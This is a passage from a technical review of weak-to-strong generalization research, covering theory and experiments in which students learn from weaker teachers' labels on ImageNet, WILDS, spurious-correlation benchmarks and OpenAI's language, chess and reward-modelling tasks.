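For instance, suppose d_w is 200, d_s is 100 and N is 10,000, with n large enough that the two factors in front are nearly equal. With an overlap of 10, the expression in brackets is 11.9, so the student has about 6 percent of the teacher's noise error. With an overlap of 90, the expression is 91.1 and the student has about 46 percent of that error. In Dong and colleagues' simulations, the student beat its teacher at both overlaps. With the smaller overlap and a moderate n, it also beat the same student model trained directly on the teacher's n true labels. When they made the label noise very small, the student could fail to outperform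 the teacher.

That last result limits how much the theory can explain about AlexNet. AlexNet trained on 1.28 million images with mostly correct labels, so its errors probably come more from what its features can't represent than from noisy labels, and the theory explains less about errors of that kind.

Dong and colleagues tested their ideas by estimating age from photographs. The UTKFace dataset contains 23,708 face pictures of people aged 0 to 116, and they used 20,000 for training and the rest for testing. The student was a linear model on features from CLIP ViT-B/32, and the teachers were linear models on features from five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. They calculated PGR from squared errors instead of accuracies and repeated each run 10 times.

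PGR tended to be higher when the student's features had fewer relevant directions than the teacher's, and when the estimated overlap was a smaller share of d_w. More weak labels raised PGR, with diminishing returns, while more true labels for the teacher lowered it. Adding random noise to the ages also raised PGR, which fits the theory. But noise also makes the teacher worse, which leaves more to recover, so the higher PGR doesn't mean that noise makes the student better.

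The evidence about overlap is weaker than it looks. CLIP and the ResNets produce different numbers of features with no common coordinates, so Dong and colleagues matched them with a random rotation before measuring the overlap. Whatever the models have learned, this procedure gives an average overlap of d_s × d_w/D, where D is the larger of the two feature counts. Because the student is always the same, the overlap as a share of d_w depends mainly on how many features each ResNet outputs. Comparing how the two sets of features vary across the same faces would be more informative. Dong and colleagues do cite concurrent experiments by Goel and colleagues, who found less weak-to-strong generalization between more similar models.

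### Early correction and overtraining

The misfit theorem describes the student after it has found the best fit to the weak labels. A flexible network may be most accurate well before that. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, followed a small convolutional network through training with a weaker convolutional teacher.

Their artificial images each have three patches. One contains random noise, and the other two contain patterns that depend on which of two classes the image belongs to. Some patterns are easy and others hard. An easy pattern always looks the same, while a hard one can also appear with the sign of every value reversed. Some images contain only easy patterns, some only hard ones, and some one of each.

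The linear teacher applies a single filter to every patch and adds up the results. If the filter responds positively to a hard pattern, it responds negatively to the sign-reversed pattern, so the teacher can do no better than chance on images with only hard patterns. The student has many filters followed by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. It can use one filter for the pattern and another for the sign-reversed pattern, so it can classify every image correctly.

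Images that contain both an easy and a hard pattern make weak-to-strong generalization possible. The teacher labels them correctly because it recognises the easy pattern. The student then learns the hard pattern from these labels and can use it on images where the teacher has to guess. For example, a teacher that recognises only dogs' faces can still label many pictures that also show a tail, and the student can learn about tails from those pictures.

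Oh and colleagues prove that, when data are plentiful, the student passes through an early stage of training when it correctly classifies every training image, including those the teacher mislabelled. At that stage, it disagrees with the weak labels exactly where the teacher is wrong, and its error on new images is close to zero.

Further training can undo the gain. Oh and colleagues observed this decline in experiments but haven't proved it. Their informal explanation is that the student has little left to learn from the correct labels, so the wrong ones increasingly determine its updates. With the logistic loss they use, an image's weight in the update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^z), where z is positive if the student agrees with the label, negative if it disagrees, and further from zero the more confident it is. At z = 4, a correctly labelled image has a weight of 0.018. A wrongly labelled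 image that the student classifies correctly with the same confidence has z = −4 and a weight of 0.982, about 55 times as much.

Oh and colleagues prove that the student can learn the hard patterns if it has enough images, even though it eventually fits every wrong label. Below a certain number of images, it fits the training labels mainly by memorising the noise in individual images, and it keeps making errors on the hard images.

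All three cases used a teacher that was 85.1 percent accurate. With 75 weakly labelled images, the student fitted every label but was about as accurate as the teacher on new images. With 2,000, it ended up more accurate than the teacher. With 20,000, it became almost perfectly accurate early in training and then got worse as it fitted more of the weak labels.

Oh and colleagues also built a harder version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2 percent of their brightness, surrounded every digit with noise, and joined pairs in which both digits were odd or both even. The task was to tell odd pairs from even ones. A small fully connected network trained on 500 true labels taught a convolutional network with three convolutional layers. The table gives average accuracies in percent over five runs, after 300 epochs:

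| Weakly labelled images | Teacher | Student | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06 | 84.62 | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93 | 88.34 | 2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42 | 88.46 | 2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69 | 87.44 | 0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86 | 86.55 | 0.69 |

The gain rises and then falls, which is consistent with the theory if 300 epochs are too many for the larger sets. But the student's accuracy varied between runs, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 4.0 points. The gain at 1,000 images is fairly reliable, but the later decline is less than two standard errors. Accuracies from earlier in training would show more directly whether overtraining caused the decline.

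The risk probably differs between the ImageNet students. OpenAI trained its DINO probes for 5 or 20 epochs. The probes have too few features to fit arbitrary labels for 40,000 images, though they can still learn AlexNet's systematic errors. The MAE students in the AdaptConf experiments seem to be at greater risk, because Guo and colleagues trained all of the students' weights for 100 epochs.

A confidence loss should help against overtraining. Giving the student's own prediction half the weight would cut the pull towards the wrong class from 0.98 to 0.48 for the wrongly labelled image above, and leave the pull from the correctly labelled image at 0.018. Oh and colleagues leave the analysis of such losses to future work.

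## Shifted domains and a side-by-side test of methods, 2025 and 2026

In most of the experiments so far, the teacher labelled images much like those it had trained on. Human supervisors can't count on that. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who knows one type of scan and misreads those from a different machine. In October 2025 they reported that students trained on AlexNet's labels recover far less of the performance gap when AlexNet labels unfamiliar images, and sometimes end up less accurate than AlexNet. They also ran eight training methods on OpenAI's original pair, AlexNet and DINO ViT-B/8. Earlier papers had tested several of these methods only on different models.

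### Corrupted photographs

ImageNet-C contains ImageNet's validation images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, noise and fog. Jeon and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on clean images to label the damaged ones, trained a DINO ResNet-50 student on those labels, and tested the student on images with the same damage. They did this with the standard AlexNet and with AlexNets whose final layer they had retrained. The table shows some of the results in percent. The accuracies are for the standard AlexNet.

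| Damage | AlexNet | Strong ceiling | PGR, standard AlexNet | PGR, retrained AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.26 | 64.00 | 74.0 | not reported |
| Saturation | 45.72 | 59.68 | 44.4 | 20.9 |
| JPEG compression | 37.66 | 53.00 | 9.6 | −4.4 |
| Spatter | 23.08 | 48.30 | 3.0 | −3.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.06 | 40.06 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Glass blur | 10.68 | 30.92 | −9.0 | −7.8 |

A negative PGR means that the student is less accurate than its teacher. Jeon and colleagues report this outcome for 11 of the 19 kinds of damage and call weak-to-strong generalization infeasible there. They get this count by averaging the results of two versions of the experiment, which separately have 6 and 14 failures. The 11 include fog, for which the reported PGR in the retrained version is −2.75 even though the student was more accurate than AlexNet (14.04 percent versus 13.92). Using the PGR implied by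 those accuracies would reduce the count to 10.

The student mostly failed to improve on AlexNet, but it never fell more than 2 percentage points below it. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet labels only 5 percent of the images correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the other classes, a student with enough images could still average them out. The student stayed near 5 percent, so AlexNet's errors on noisy images are probably quite consistent.

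These runs don't separate the effect of unfamiliar images from the effect of an inaccurate teacher. Damaging the images lowers AlexNet's accuracy, and Liu and Alahi had already found that PGR falls as the teacher gets worse, even without a shift. A useful control would be an AlexNet that scores 5 or 38 percent on clean photographs.

### New cameras, hospitals and years

To test more natural shifts, Jeon and colleagues used three datasets from WILDS, a collection for testing classifiers on unfamiliar data. iWildCam has pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, which a model must sort by species. Camelyon17 has microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, some of which contain a tumour. FMoW has satellite images of different kinds of buildings and land use, taken over several years.

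AlexNet is trained on images from one set of cameras, hospitals or years, and the student is trained and tested on images from others. Jeon and colleagues randomly split the validation set that WILDS reserves for unfamiliar domains, using 70 percent to train the student on AlexNet's labels, 10 percent to choose settings and 20 percent for testing. The student's training and test images therefore come from the same distribution, which differs from that of AlexNet's training images.

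This makes the ceilings high, because the ceiling model trains on true labels from the same cameras or hospitals as the test images. On iWildCam it reaches 94.76 percent, while AlexNet reaches 43.83. A wildlife camera often takes several nearly identical pictures of one animal, so a random split probably puts some of them on both sides of the split. That would help the ceiling model more than a student whose labels for those pictures are wrong.

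The next table gives the average student accuracy over ten runs, with PGR in brackets, both in percent. In bootstrapping, AlexNet teaches a DINO ResNet-50, which then teaches the ViT-B/8. The simple ensemble averages three AlexNets' labels, and the Bayesian ensemble is based on the method of Cui and colleagues. Co-supervision is Liu and Alahi's method with specialist teachers, and it uses seven AlexNets, or five for Camelyon17.

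| Method | Teachers | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet itself | – | 43.83 | 66.90 | 26.18 |
| Plain training | 1 | 46.82 (4.2) | 67.83 (2.5) | 25.68 (−1.3) |
| Confidence loss | 1 | 47.97 (6.5) | 68.90 (5.9) | 24.75 (−4.0) |
| Bootstrapping | 1 | 48.76 (8.1) | 70.84 (12.2) | 25.97 (−0.4) |
| AdaptConf | 1 | 47.92 (6.4) | 67.85 (2.5) | 25.57 (−1.6) |
| Simple ensemble | 3 | 49.38 (9.7) | 72.18 (17.1) | 27.54 (4.3) |
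| Bayesian ensemble | 3 | 49.96 (10.9) | 68.74 (5.1) | 25.89 (−0.7) |
| RAVEN | 3 | 52.79 (16.3) | 73.67 (21.5) | 29.46 (10.1) |
| Co-supervision | 7 or 5 | 49.83 (10.0) | 70.00 (14.1) | 28.70 (13.2) |
| RAVEN | 7 or 5 | 55.46 (22.1) | 73.45 (21.5) | 31.85 (14.1) |
| Strong ceiling | – | 94.76 | 97.93 | 59.72 |

On FMoW, every student with a single teacher scored below AlexNet, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. The standard deviation between runs was about 1.5 points for the students and 2.9 for AlexNet, so some of these students may have matched their teacher. The failure was much clearer on iWildCam when each AlexNet had trained on only some of the locations. Those AlexNets averaged 53.80 percent, and their students averaged 48.41 percent with plain training.

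The confidence loss gave the worst result on FMoW, as one would expect when the student is less often right than its teacher.

PGR is hard to compare across methods in this table because the formula subtracts the average accuracy of the teachers each method uses. On FMoW, co-supervision has a higher PGR than RAVEN with three teachers (13.2 against 10.1) but a lower accuracy. Co-supervision's specialist teachers must be less accurate on average, which leaves a larger gap to recover.

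### How RAVEN weights its teachers

Jeon and colleagues propose a method called RAVEN, short for "robust adaptive weighting". It exploits variation among the AlexNet teachers, which can have nearly equal accuracy on familiar images but differ widely on unfamiliar ones. On iWildCam, their accuracies had a standard deviation of 6.6 points. If the program could identify the teacher that is most accurate on images from the new cameras, the student could learn mainly from that one.

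1. Jeon and colleagues train several AlexNets from different random starting points. The AlexNets don't change after that.
2. Each of M teachers starts with the weight 1/M. The student's target for an image is the weighted average Σ θᵢ fᵢ(x), where fᵢ(x) is teacher i's soft label and θᵢ its weight.
3. At first, the student trains only on "easy" images, those for which all the teachers choose the same class. The weights stay equal. This phase takes 10, 20 or 50 percent of the training steps.
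4. The student then trains on all the images. After each batch, the program adjusts both the student's linear layer and the teachers' weights to reduce the cross-entropy between the target and the student's predictions.
5. It raises any weight below 0.000001 to that value and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

The loss in step 4 equals Σ θᵢCᵢ, where Cᵢ is the cross-entropy between teacher i's labels and the student's predictions. The program therefore shifts weight towards the teachers whose labels best match the student's predictions. Suppose the student gives a picture a probability of 0.7 for deer and 0.3 for cattle, and three teachers give deer 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The cross-entropies are 0.44, 0.70 and 1.12, so the first teacher gains weight and the third loses it. The target for deer is 0.53 with equal weights and rises to 0.73 with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

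Because this loss is linear in the weights, minimising it completely would give practically all the weight to one teacher, though small steps delay that. More confident teachers also tend to gain more weight. The second teacher picks deer too, but its loss is higher than the first's because it is less sure. A teacher that confidently makes the same mistake as the student would also gain weight, so the student first trains on images where the teachers agree.

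Removing parts of the method shows how much each one contributes. These are averages over the three datasets:

| Version | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher | 46.78% | 1.80% |
| Three teachers, equal weights | 49.76% | 10.39% |
| Equal weights, easy images first | 50.51% | 10.67% |
| Learned weights, no easy start | 51.37% | 14.28% |
| Full RAVEN | 51.97% | 16.09% |

Using three teachers accounts for more than half of the gain in PGR, and learning their weights accounts for most of the rest. Starting with easy images added little on average and slightly lowered accuracy on FMoW. A student trained only on easy images reached 50.10 percent, so the disputed images contribute almost nothing when the teachers have equal weights. Learning separate weights for every image reached 50.11 percent, which was worse than learning one weight per teacher. Jeon and colleagues think the larger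 number of weights is harder to optimise.

RAVEN's headline 55 percent improvement over the best alternative is a relative change in PGR, from 10.39 to 16.09 percent, and amounts to roughly 2 points of accuracy. Compared with the simple ensemble, RAVEN gains 3.4 points on iWildCam, 1.5 on Camelyon17 and 1.9 on FMoW, and each gain is smaller than RAVEN's standard deviation between runs. Averages over ten runs are more precise than single runs, so the gain on iWildCam is probably real, but the gain on Camelyon17 may not be. RAVEN's lead over plain training, 3.8 to 6.0 points, is larger than the spread between runs on all three datasets.

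Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN usually gives the highest weight to the AlexNet that is most accurate on the test images, although it never sees their true labels. Students trained only on the best of the three AlexNets, which the researchers picked using the true labels, averaged 51.66 percent, about the same as RAVEN's 51.97. But when RAVEN chose wrongly, the teachers' accuracies tended to be further apart, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points on iWildCam, compared with 7.1 when it chose correctly. RAVEN may therefore make more mistakes in cases where choosing the wrong teacher can reduce accuracy more.

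The theory in their appendix assumes that the teachers' average resembles the best teacher's predictions and that the best teacher is also the most confident. This comes close to assuming the result, so the theory doesn't settle when the method will work. Li and Cai, who proved that unlabelled data can't always reveal the best weights for a linear student, also show that the most accurate teacher isn't necessarily the best one to learn from. In one of their examples, teachers with the same average error produce student errors of 3 or 6, depending on whether the student's features can express the teachers' largest mistakes. Among the AlexNets, though, more accurate teachers generally had more accurate students.

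### Eight methods on ImageNet

Jeon and colleagues also compared the methods without a shift, on ImageNet's ordinary validation images. They gave the pretrained AlexNet a new final layer and trained it for 20 epochs, using different random seeds to get several teachers. These AlexNets averaged 54.90 percent accuracy, and DINO ViT-B/8's ceiling was 74.49 percent. The table gives averages ± standard deviations over ten runs.

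| Method | Teachers | Student accuracy (%) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-supervision | 7 | 68.60 ± 0.24 | 69.54 |
| RAVEN | 7 | 68.35 ± 0.04 | 68.60 |
| Confidence loss | 1 | 68.26 ± 0.12 | 68.12 |
| RAVEN | 3 | 67.90 ± 0.11 | 66.33 |
| AdaptConf | 1 | 67.88 ± 0.04 | 65.87 |
| Simple ensemble | 3 | 67.11 ± 0.20 | 62.02 |
| Plain training | 1 | 66.83 ± 0.10 | 60.97 |
| Bootstrapping | 1 | 65.72 ± 0.08 | 55.39 |
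| Bayesian ensemble | 3 | 49.98 ± 0.06 | −23.99 |

Plain training gives a student with nearly the same accuracy as the one trained with OpenAI's released code, which reached 66.6 percent. The 64.2 percent in OpenAI's paper is far outside the spread of these runs. The AlexNets and training settings differ slightly, but the rerun makes a PGR near 60 percent more believable for this pair than the published 41.5 percent.

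The confidence loss, AdaptConf, RAVEN and co-supervision all beat plain training by more than a point, which is at least seven times the larger standard deviation in each comparison. The order among these four is much less certain. RAVEN with three teachers and AdaptConf with one differ by 0.02 points. RAVEN with seven teachers leads the confidence loss by 0.09 points, less than the confidence loss's standard deviation, so six additional AlexNets gave no clear advantage over a change in the loss. Co-supervision leads RAVEN by 0.25 points, about equal to co-supervision's own standard deviation. However, the confidence loss beats AdaptConf by 0.38 points, which is more than the spread and reverses the order that Guo and colleagues found.

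The reported spreads understate the uncertainty. Each run takes its ensemble from overlapping groups of AlexNets, so runs with seven teachers share most of them, which may explain a standard deviation as low as 0.04. The spreads also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test images. With 10,000 images, as in OpenAI's experiment, the difference between two students has a standard error of about 0.2 points, by the same rough estimate used for AdaptConf's earlier ImageNet margin. Repeating the runs on the same images doesn't reduce this error.

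Tuning may also have favoured some methods. Jeon and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest validation loss for each method, but don't say whether that loss used true labels or AlexNet's. Their grid for RAVEN has 192 combinations of learning rates, epochs and length of the easy phase. With the same ranges for its two settings, plain training would have only 16. A larger search is more likely to find a lucky combination, though RAVEN didn't come first on ImageNet.

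The Bayesian ensemble's PGR of −24 percent means that its students scored about 5 points below their teachers, almost a quarter of the gap between teacher and ceiling. The same method came second among the three-teacher methods on iWildCam, and it beat the best single teacher in Cui and colleagues' own test on text. Jeon and colleagues wrote their own version of the method, so the failure could come from their code or from the increase to 1,000 classes.

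The table also helps address a weakness in Liu and Alahi's experiment, which compared specialists only with a single, barely trained generalist. The AlexNets in the table are better trained, and co-supervision beats plain training by 8.6 points of PGR, compared with more than 15 in Liu and Alahi's experiment. Seven generalists with learned weights come within a point of the specialists' PGR, so most of the benefit doesn't seem to require specialisation, at least on ImageNet.

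### Misleading backgrounds

Two collections can also hold the same kinds of picture in different proportions. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, 95 percent of the training images show waterbirds over water or landbirds over land. A classifier can do well on these images by using the background, but then fail on a duck in a forest. The link between background and label is called a spurious correlation, and the images with unusual combinations are called the minority group.

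Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked what happens when the minority's share differs between the teacher's training images and the images it labels. They first analysed linear models. Call the share in the teacher's training set a and the share in the weakly labelled set b. If the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, the student has unlimited weak labels and the test set is balanced, the errors are proportional to

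teacher: p + m(½ − a)²

student: 1 + m(b − a)²

Here p is at least 2 and grows with the number of features the teacher uses for the background, and m measures how far apart the two groups are in those features.

With p = 2 and m = 20, a teacher trained with a minority share of 0.4 has an error of 2.2. Its student has an error of 1 if the weakly labelled images have the same minority share, but if their share is 0.1, the student's error is 2.8, which is worse than the teacher's. More images can't fix this, since the formula already assumes an unlimited number.

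The formula also implies that balancing the student's images can increase its error. With a heavily biased teacher, a = 0.05, the student's error is 1 if b is also 0.05 and about 5 if b is 0.5. Such a teacher is least reliable on the unusual combinations, so adding more of them gives the student more wrong labels. A student with better features can learn what a duck looks like from typical pictures and then recognise one in a forest.

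Liu and colleagues tested this with ten pairings of five pretrained networks, including ResNet-18, DINOv2, MAE and CLIP, and trained only a linear layer on each. Besides Waterbirds, they used faces in which age and gender are correlated, cats and dogs in indoor and outdoor scenes, and ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes. One version of ImageNet-9 puts each object on a background from another image of its own class, and the other uses random backgrounds. Raising the minority's share of the weakly labelled set increased the student's gain in average accuracy in 36 of 40 cases when the teacher was trained on balanced groups, but reduced it in 32 of 40 when the teacher was biased. The teacher stayed the same within each comparison, so the changes in gain came from the student's accuracy.

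They also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which images belong to the minority. After ordinary training, they select the images on which the student is most confident and train it on them again with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is now the student's probability for the weak label. Each image's gradient is p^q times what it would be under cross-entropy. At q = 0.7, if the student gives a weak label a probability of 0.02, the gradient is only about 6 percent as large. This limits the overtraining on wrong labels that Oh and colleagues described.

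The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative gains were 7.0 percent on Waterbirds, 4.3 percent on the faces, 7.5 percent on the cats and dogs, and 11.7 percent on ImageNet-9. For a student at 80 percent accuracy, a relative gain of 7 percent is 5.6 points. When the teacher was biased and the weakly labelled images were balanced, selecting confident images accounted for most of the improvement. Using all the images instead lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on Waterbirds and 5.1 on ImageNet-9, while returning to cross-entropy lowered it by 1.0 and 0.5. The confident images came almost entirely from the majority group, so selecting them moved the minority group's share back towards its share in the teacher's data.

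Liu and colleagues tried up to 14 combinations of q and the share of images to keep. They held back part of the balanced test data for validation "when required". If they used its true labels to choose the settings, someone without such labels should expect smaller gains from the remedy and a smaller advantage over OpenAI's confidence loss on Waterbirds. In their Waterbirds results, the remedy's relative gain in average accuracy was 5 to 6 percentage points larger than that of the confidence loss.

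### CLIP students and class names

Li and colleagues' 2025 study of CLIP on DomainNet changes what the student has learned before training. It involves no domain shift, because the teacher and student work with the same style of image. The teachers were small ResNets and vision transformers, trained for three epochs.

Their method, class prototype learning, gives each class an adjustable vector, called a prototype, which starts as CLIP's encoding of a phrase such as "a photo of a violin". It assigns an image to the class whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity to the image's features. CLIP's image encoder stays frozen.

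The table compares this with a linear probe trained by plain distillation. The ceiling is the best result from three ways of training CLIP on true labels. The PGRs in brackets are calculated from the published accuracies, and all figures are percentages.

| Style | Teacher | Ceiling | Linear probe | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 67.15 | 74.27 | 70.69 (50) | 73.10 (84) |
| Infographics | 31.71 | 50.84 | 35.78 (21) | 46.14 (75) |
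| Paintings | 67.90 | 72.24 | 68.28 (9) | 71.80 (90) |
| Quick drawings | 46.70 | 49.92 | 48.15 (45) | 47.96 (39) |
| Photographs | 85.10 | 85.34 | 83.66 (−600) | 85.41 (129) |
| Sketches | 52.26 | 66.64 | 59.88 (53) | 64.01 (82) |

The PGRs for photographs mean little, because the teacher is only 0.24 points below the ceiling. Prototypes help a great deal in the other domains except quick drawings, which CLIP handles poorly from the start.

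In a test on clip art with five teachers, the teachers' accuracy ranged from 51.33 to 69.47 percent, while the prototype students' accuracy ranged only from 71.84 to 72.47 percent. Because the students' accuracy depended so little on the teacher, they probably had most of their knowledge already. The natural control is CLIP's accuracy with the initial prototypes, before any weak labels, but Li and colleagues' tables don't include it. The clip-art table also labels the prototype row "BLIP", the name of another model trained on images and text, so the probes in that table may have used a different network.

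However, class names can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, which keeps the class name and learns the words around it. With plain distillation, it averaged 60.82 percent over the six styles, slightly below the linear probe and almost 4 points below the prototypes. Replacing distillation with the confidence loss or AdaptConf didn't close that gap. Starting the prototypes from random vectors would show how much the names matter.

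A DINO student gets the class names only from AlexNet's labels, whereas CLIP's training captions make it a clear case of pretraining leakage.

Park, Song and colleagues, in *Transferable Model-agnostic Vision-Language Model Adaptation for Efficient Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, provide the missing kind of baseline for ImageNet, which is the stronger model's accuracy without help from the weaker one. Their 2026 method, TransMiter, trains a small add-on network to reproduce how fine-tuning changed a weaker CLIP's class scores, then applies it to a stronger CLIP's scores instead of training the stronger model on the weaker one's labels. The weaker model, with a ResNet-50, scored 62.91 percent after fine-tuning. The stronger one, with a ViT-B/16, scored 66.72 percent given only the class names, 69.68 percent with the add-on and 71.86 percent when fine-tuned on true labels. The PGR is 76 percent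 with the add-on, but it would be 43 percent without any help from the weaker model.

Very weak teachers do little to speed up training, and *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, also from 2026, suggests that this is because their labels are too uncertain to help much. When a small MobileNet taught a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the MobileNet's labels had an average entropy of 2.57, as uncertain as an even split among 13 classes.

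## How the image results compare with the text results

The DINO students in OpenAI's 2023 paper recovered roughly half of their performance gaps, and the AlexNet and ViT-B/8 pair recovered about 60 percent in a later rerun. No single text figure is comparable, because performance gap recovered (PGR) on text in the 2023 paper ranged from about zero to nearly 80 percent, depending on the task, the models and the training objective.

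### OpenAI's language, chess and preference tasks

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Their "GPT-2-level" model is a small member of this family, not the GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019.

The language tasks are yes-or-no tasks drawn from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. A multiple-choice science question, for example, becomes several question-and-answer pairs, and the model classifies each answer as correct or incorrect. The two classes are equally common, so random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The teacher learned from half of each dataset and supplied soft labels for the other half.

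With plain training, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between itself and a GPT-2-level teacher. Burns and colleagues also report a median PGR of only about 25 percent for their smallest teacher and largest student, so the figure for plain training is uncertain. With the confidence loss, both figures rise to nearly 80 percent. The DINO results are close to the figure of about half and around twice the 25 percent median.

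In the chess task, the model reads the moves leading up to a puzzle position and has to write the best next move. The teacher supplies only its top move as a hard label. PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40 percent when teacher and student were close in size.

Reward modelling means predicting which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to the safety problem behind the research. It also gave the worst results, with PGR usually about 10 percent and almost never above 20 percent, even when the teacher was only slightly smaller than the student.

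For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers, ignoring which answer people had preferred, and only then showed it the weak labels. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. DINO's pretraining on ImageNet's unlabelled pictures is closely comparable, because it also exposes the student to the task's data without the labels. The ImageNet students therefore start with an advantage that the language models had only in this one test.

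### Open models and differing mistakes

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiment with public models. It used Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and Llama 3 with 8 billion as the student, on OpenAI's datasets and a few additions. All the models were nearly perfect on four datasets, leaving no gap to measure. The student outperformed its teacher on each of the other 21.

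EleutherAI calculated PGR from ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold for a positive prediction. A student that improves only by moving that threshold gains accuracy but no AUC, so these PGRs are better evidence for the direction of OpenAI's result than for its size.

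Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, found results in the same direction on eight datasets, including school mathematics. They used models with 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and each smaller model taught the next larger one. Every student outperformed its teacher on average, with larger gains among the smaller models.

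Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative replication in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, using the confidence loss. On average, the students started at 75.1 percent accuracy, the teachers scored 79.2, the trained students 82.5 and the ceiling models 86.3. They don't report PGR, but these averages imply (82.5 − 79.2) / (86.3 − 79.2), or 46 percent. They dropped some weaker teachers whose students ended up worse than they started, so the figure might be lower with those teachers included.

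Their main question was why some tasks gain more than others. They measured how similarly the teacher and the untrained student err, using

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. If two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.8 on average in a two-class task, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An observed agreement of 0.84 then gives κ = 0.5.

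Students gained less when their mistakes were more similar to their teacher's, with a correlation of −0.85. Goel and colleagues measured the gain from the student's own starting accuracy, so a more accurate teacher raises the gain almost automatically. When they controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, the correlation fell to −0.35. The relationship persists but accounts for only about 12 percent of the remaining variation.

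The researchers also divided the test questions by which models got them right. The student was right on 71.9 percent of the questions that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling model got right, so it used information the teacher lacked. The student was also right on 42.2 percent of the questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from information that the teacher has and the student lacks, so the ceiling model's accuracy isn't a true upper limit.

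This second source of gain may matter even more on ImageNet, where AlexNet learned from far more true labels than DINO's ceiling probe. The same breakdown would require only the predictions of AlexNet, the student and the ceiling probe on the test images.

### Larger teachers and larger students

Averages hide an important difference between the tasks. Burns and colleagues varied the size of both models and found these patterns with plain training:

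| Task | PGR | With a larger teacher | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (median) | above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | rises | rises |
| Chess | near 0 to above 40% | rises | falls |
| Reward modelling | about 10%, rarely above 20% | stays low | stays low |

On the language tasks, PGR rises when a larger student widens the gap and falls when a smaller teacher does, so the width of the gap doesn't determine PGR.

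Liu and Alahi found that a better AlexNet head as teacher gave a higher PGR with the same DINO student, as a larger teacher did on the language and chess tasks.

The effect of the student is much less clear. In OpenAI's ImageNet experiment, the stronger DINO network had the lower PGR, as in chess, but that order reverses when full-data accuracies replace the ceilings. Jeon and colleagues offer a second comparison in the appendix to their paper on distribution shift. The table gives PGR in percent, averaged over their classification datasets for text or for images:

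| Teacher | Student | Plain training | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.7 | 15.1 |
| SqueezeNet | DINO ViT-S/8 | 14.2 | 17.7 |
| SqueezeNet | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 14.3 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-18 | DINO ViT-S/8 | 20.2 | 26.3 |
| ResNet-18 | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 27.4 | 27.5 |

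With plain training, PGR rises with student size in both families of language models. On images, it rises when the supervisor is ResNet-18 and stays flat when the supervisor is SqueezeNet, a very small convolutional network. The image students also differ in pretraining, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, a stronger vision student doesn't always recover a smaller share of the gap.

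On text, larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' errors, even though they had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones. They did not report how often the DINO students copied their teacher's errors.

Despite the resemblance between ImageNet and chess, bootstrapping through intermediate models affected them differently. It clearly helped in chess, where small steps worked better than one large one, but Jeon and colleagues found that it lowered PGR by almost 6 points on ImageNet. The intermediate ResNet-50's labels should have been more accurate than AlexNet's, but the ViT-B/8 may have copied the ResNet-50's errors more readily because both had been trained with DINO on the same images. This would fit the finding that similar models learn less from each other.

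### Why the ratios aren't on one scale

Chance accuracy is 50 percent on the language tasks and 0.1 percent on ImageNet. This difference doesn't distort PGR, because correcting each accuracy a for its chance level c, using (a − c)/(1 − c), leaves the ratio unchanged.

The number of classes affects how easily a student can average out errors. Suppose a teacher is right 60 percent of the time, its errors are independent, and the student can't tell apart 25 examples of one class. With two classes, every error supports the same wrong answer, and the majority of the 25 labels is correct about 85 percent of the time. With 1,000 classes and evenly spread errors, the correct class gets the most labels almost every time. AlexNet's errors aren't evenly spread, since it tends to confuse similar things, but they can still spread over more classes than in a two-class task. Chess is closer to ImageNet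 in this respect, because a typical position has a few dozen legal moves.

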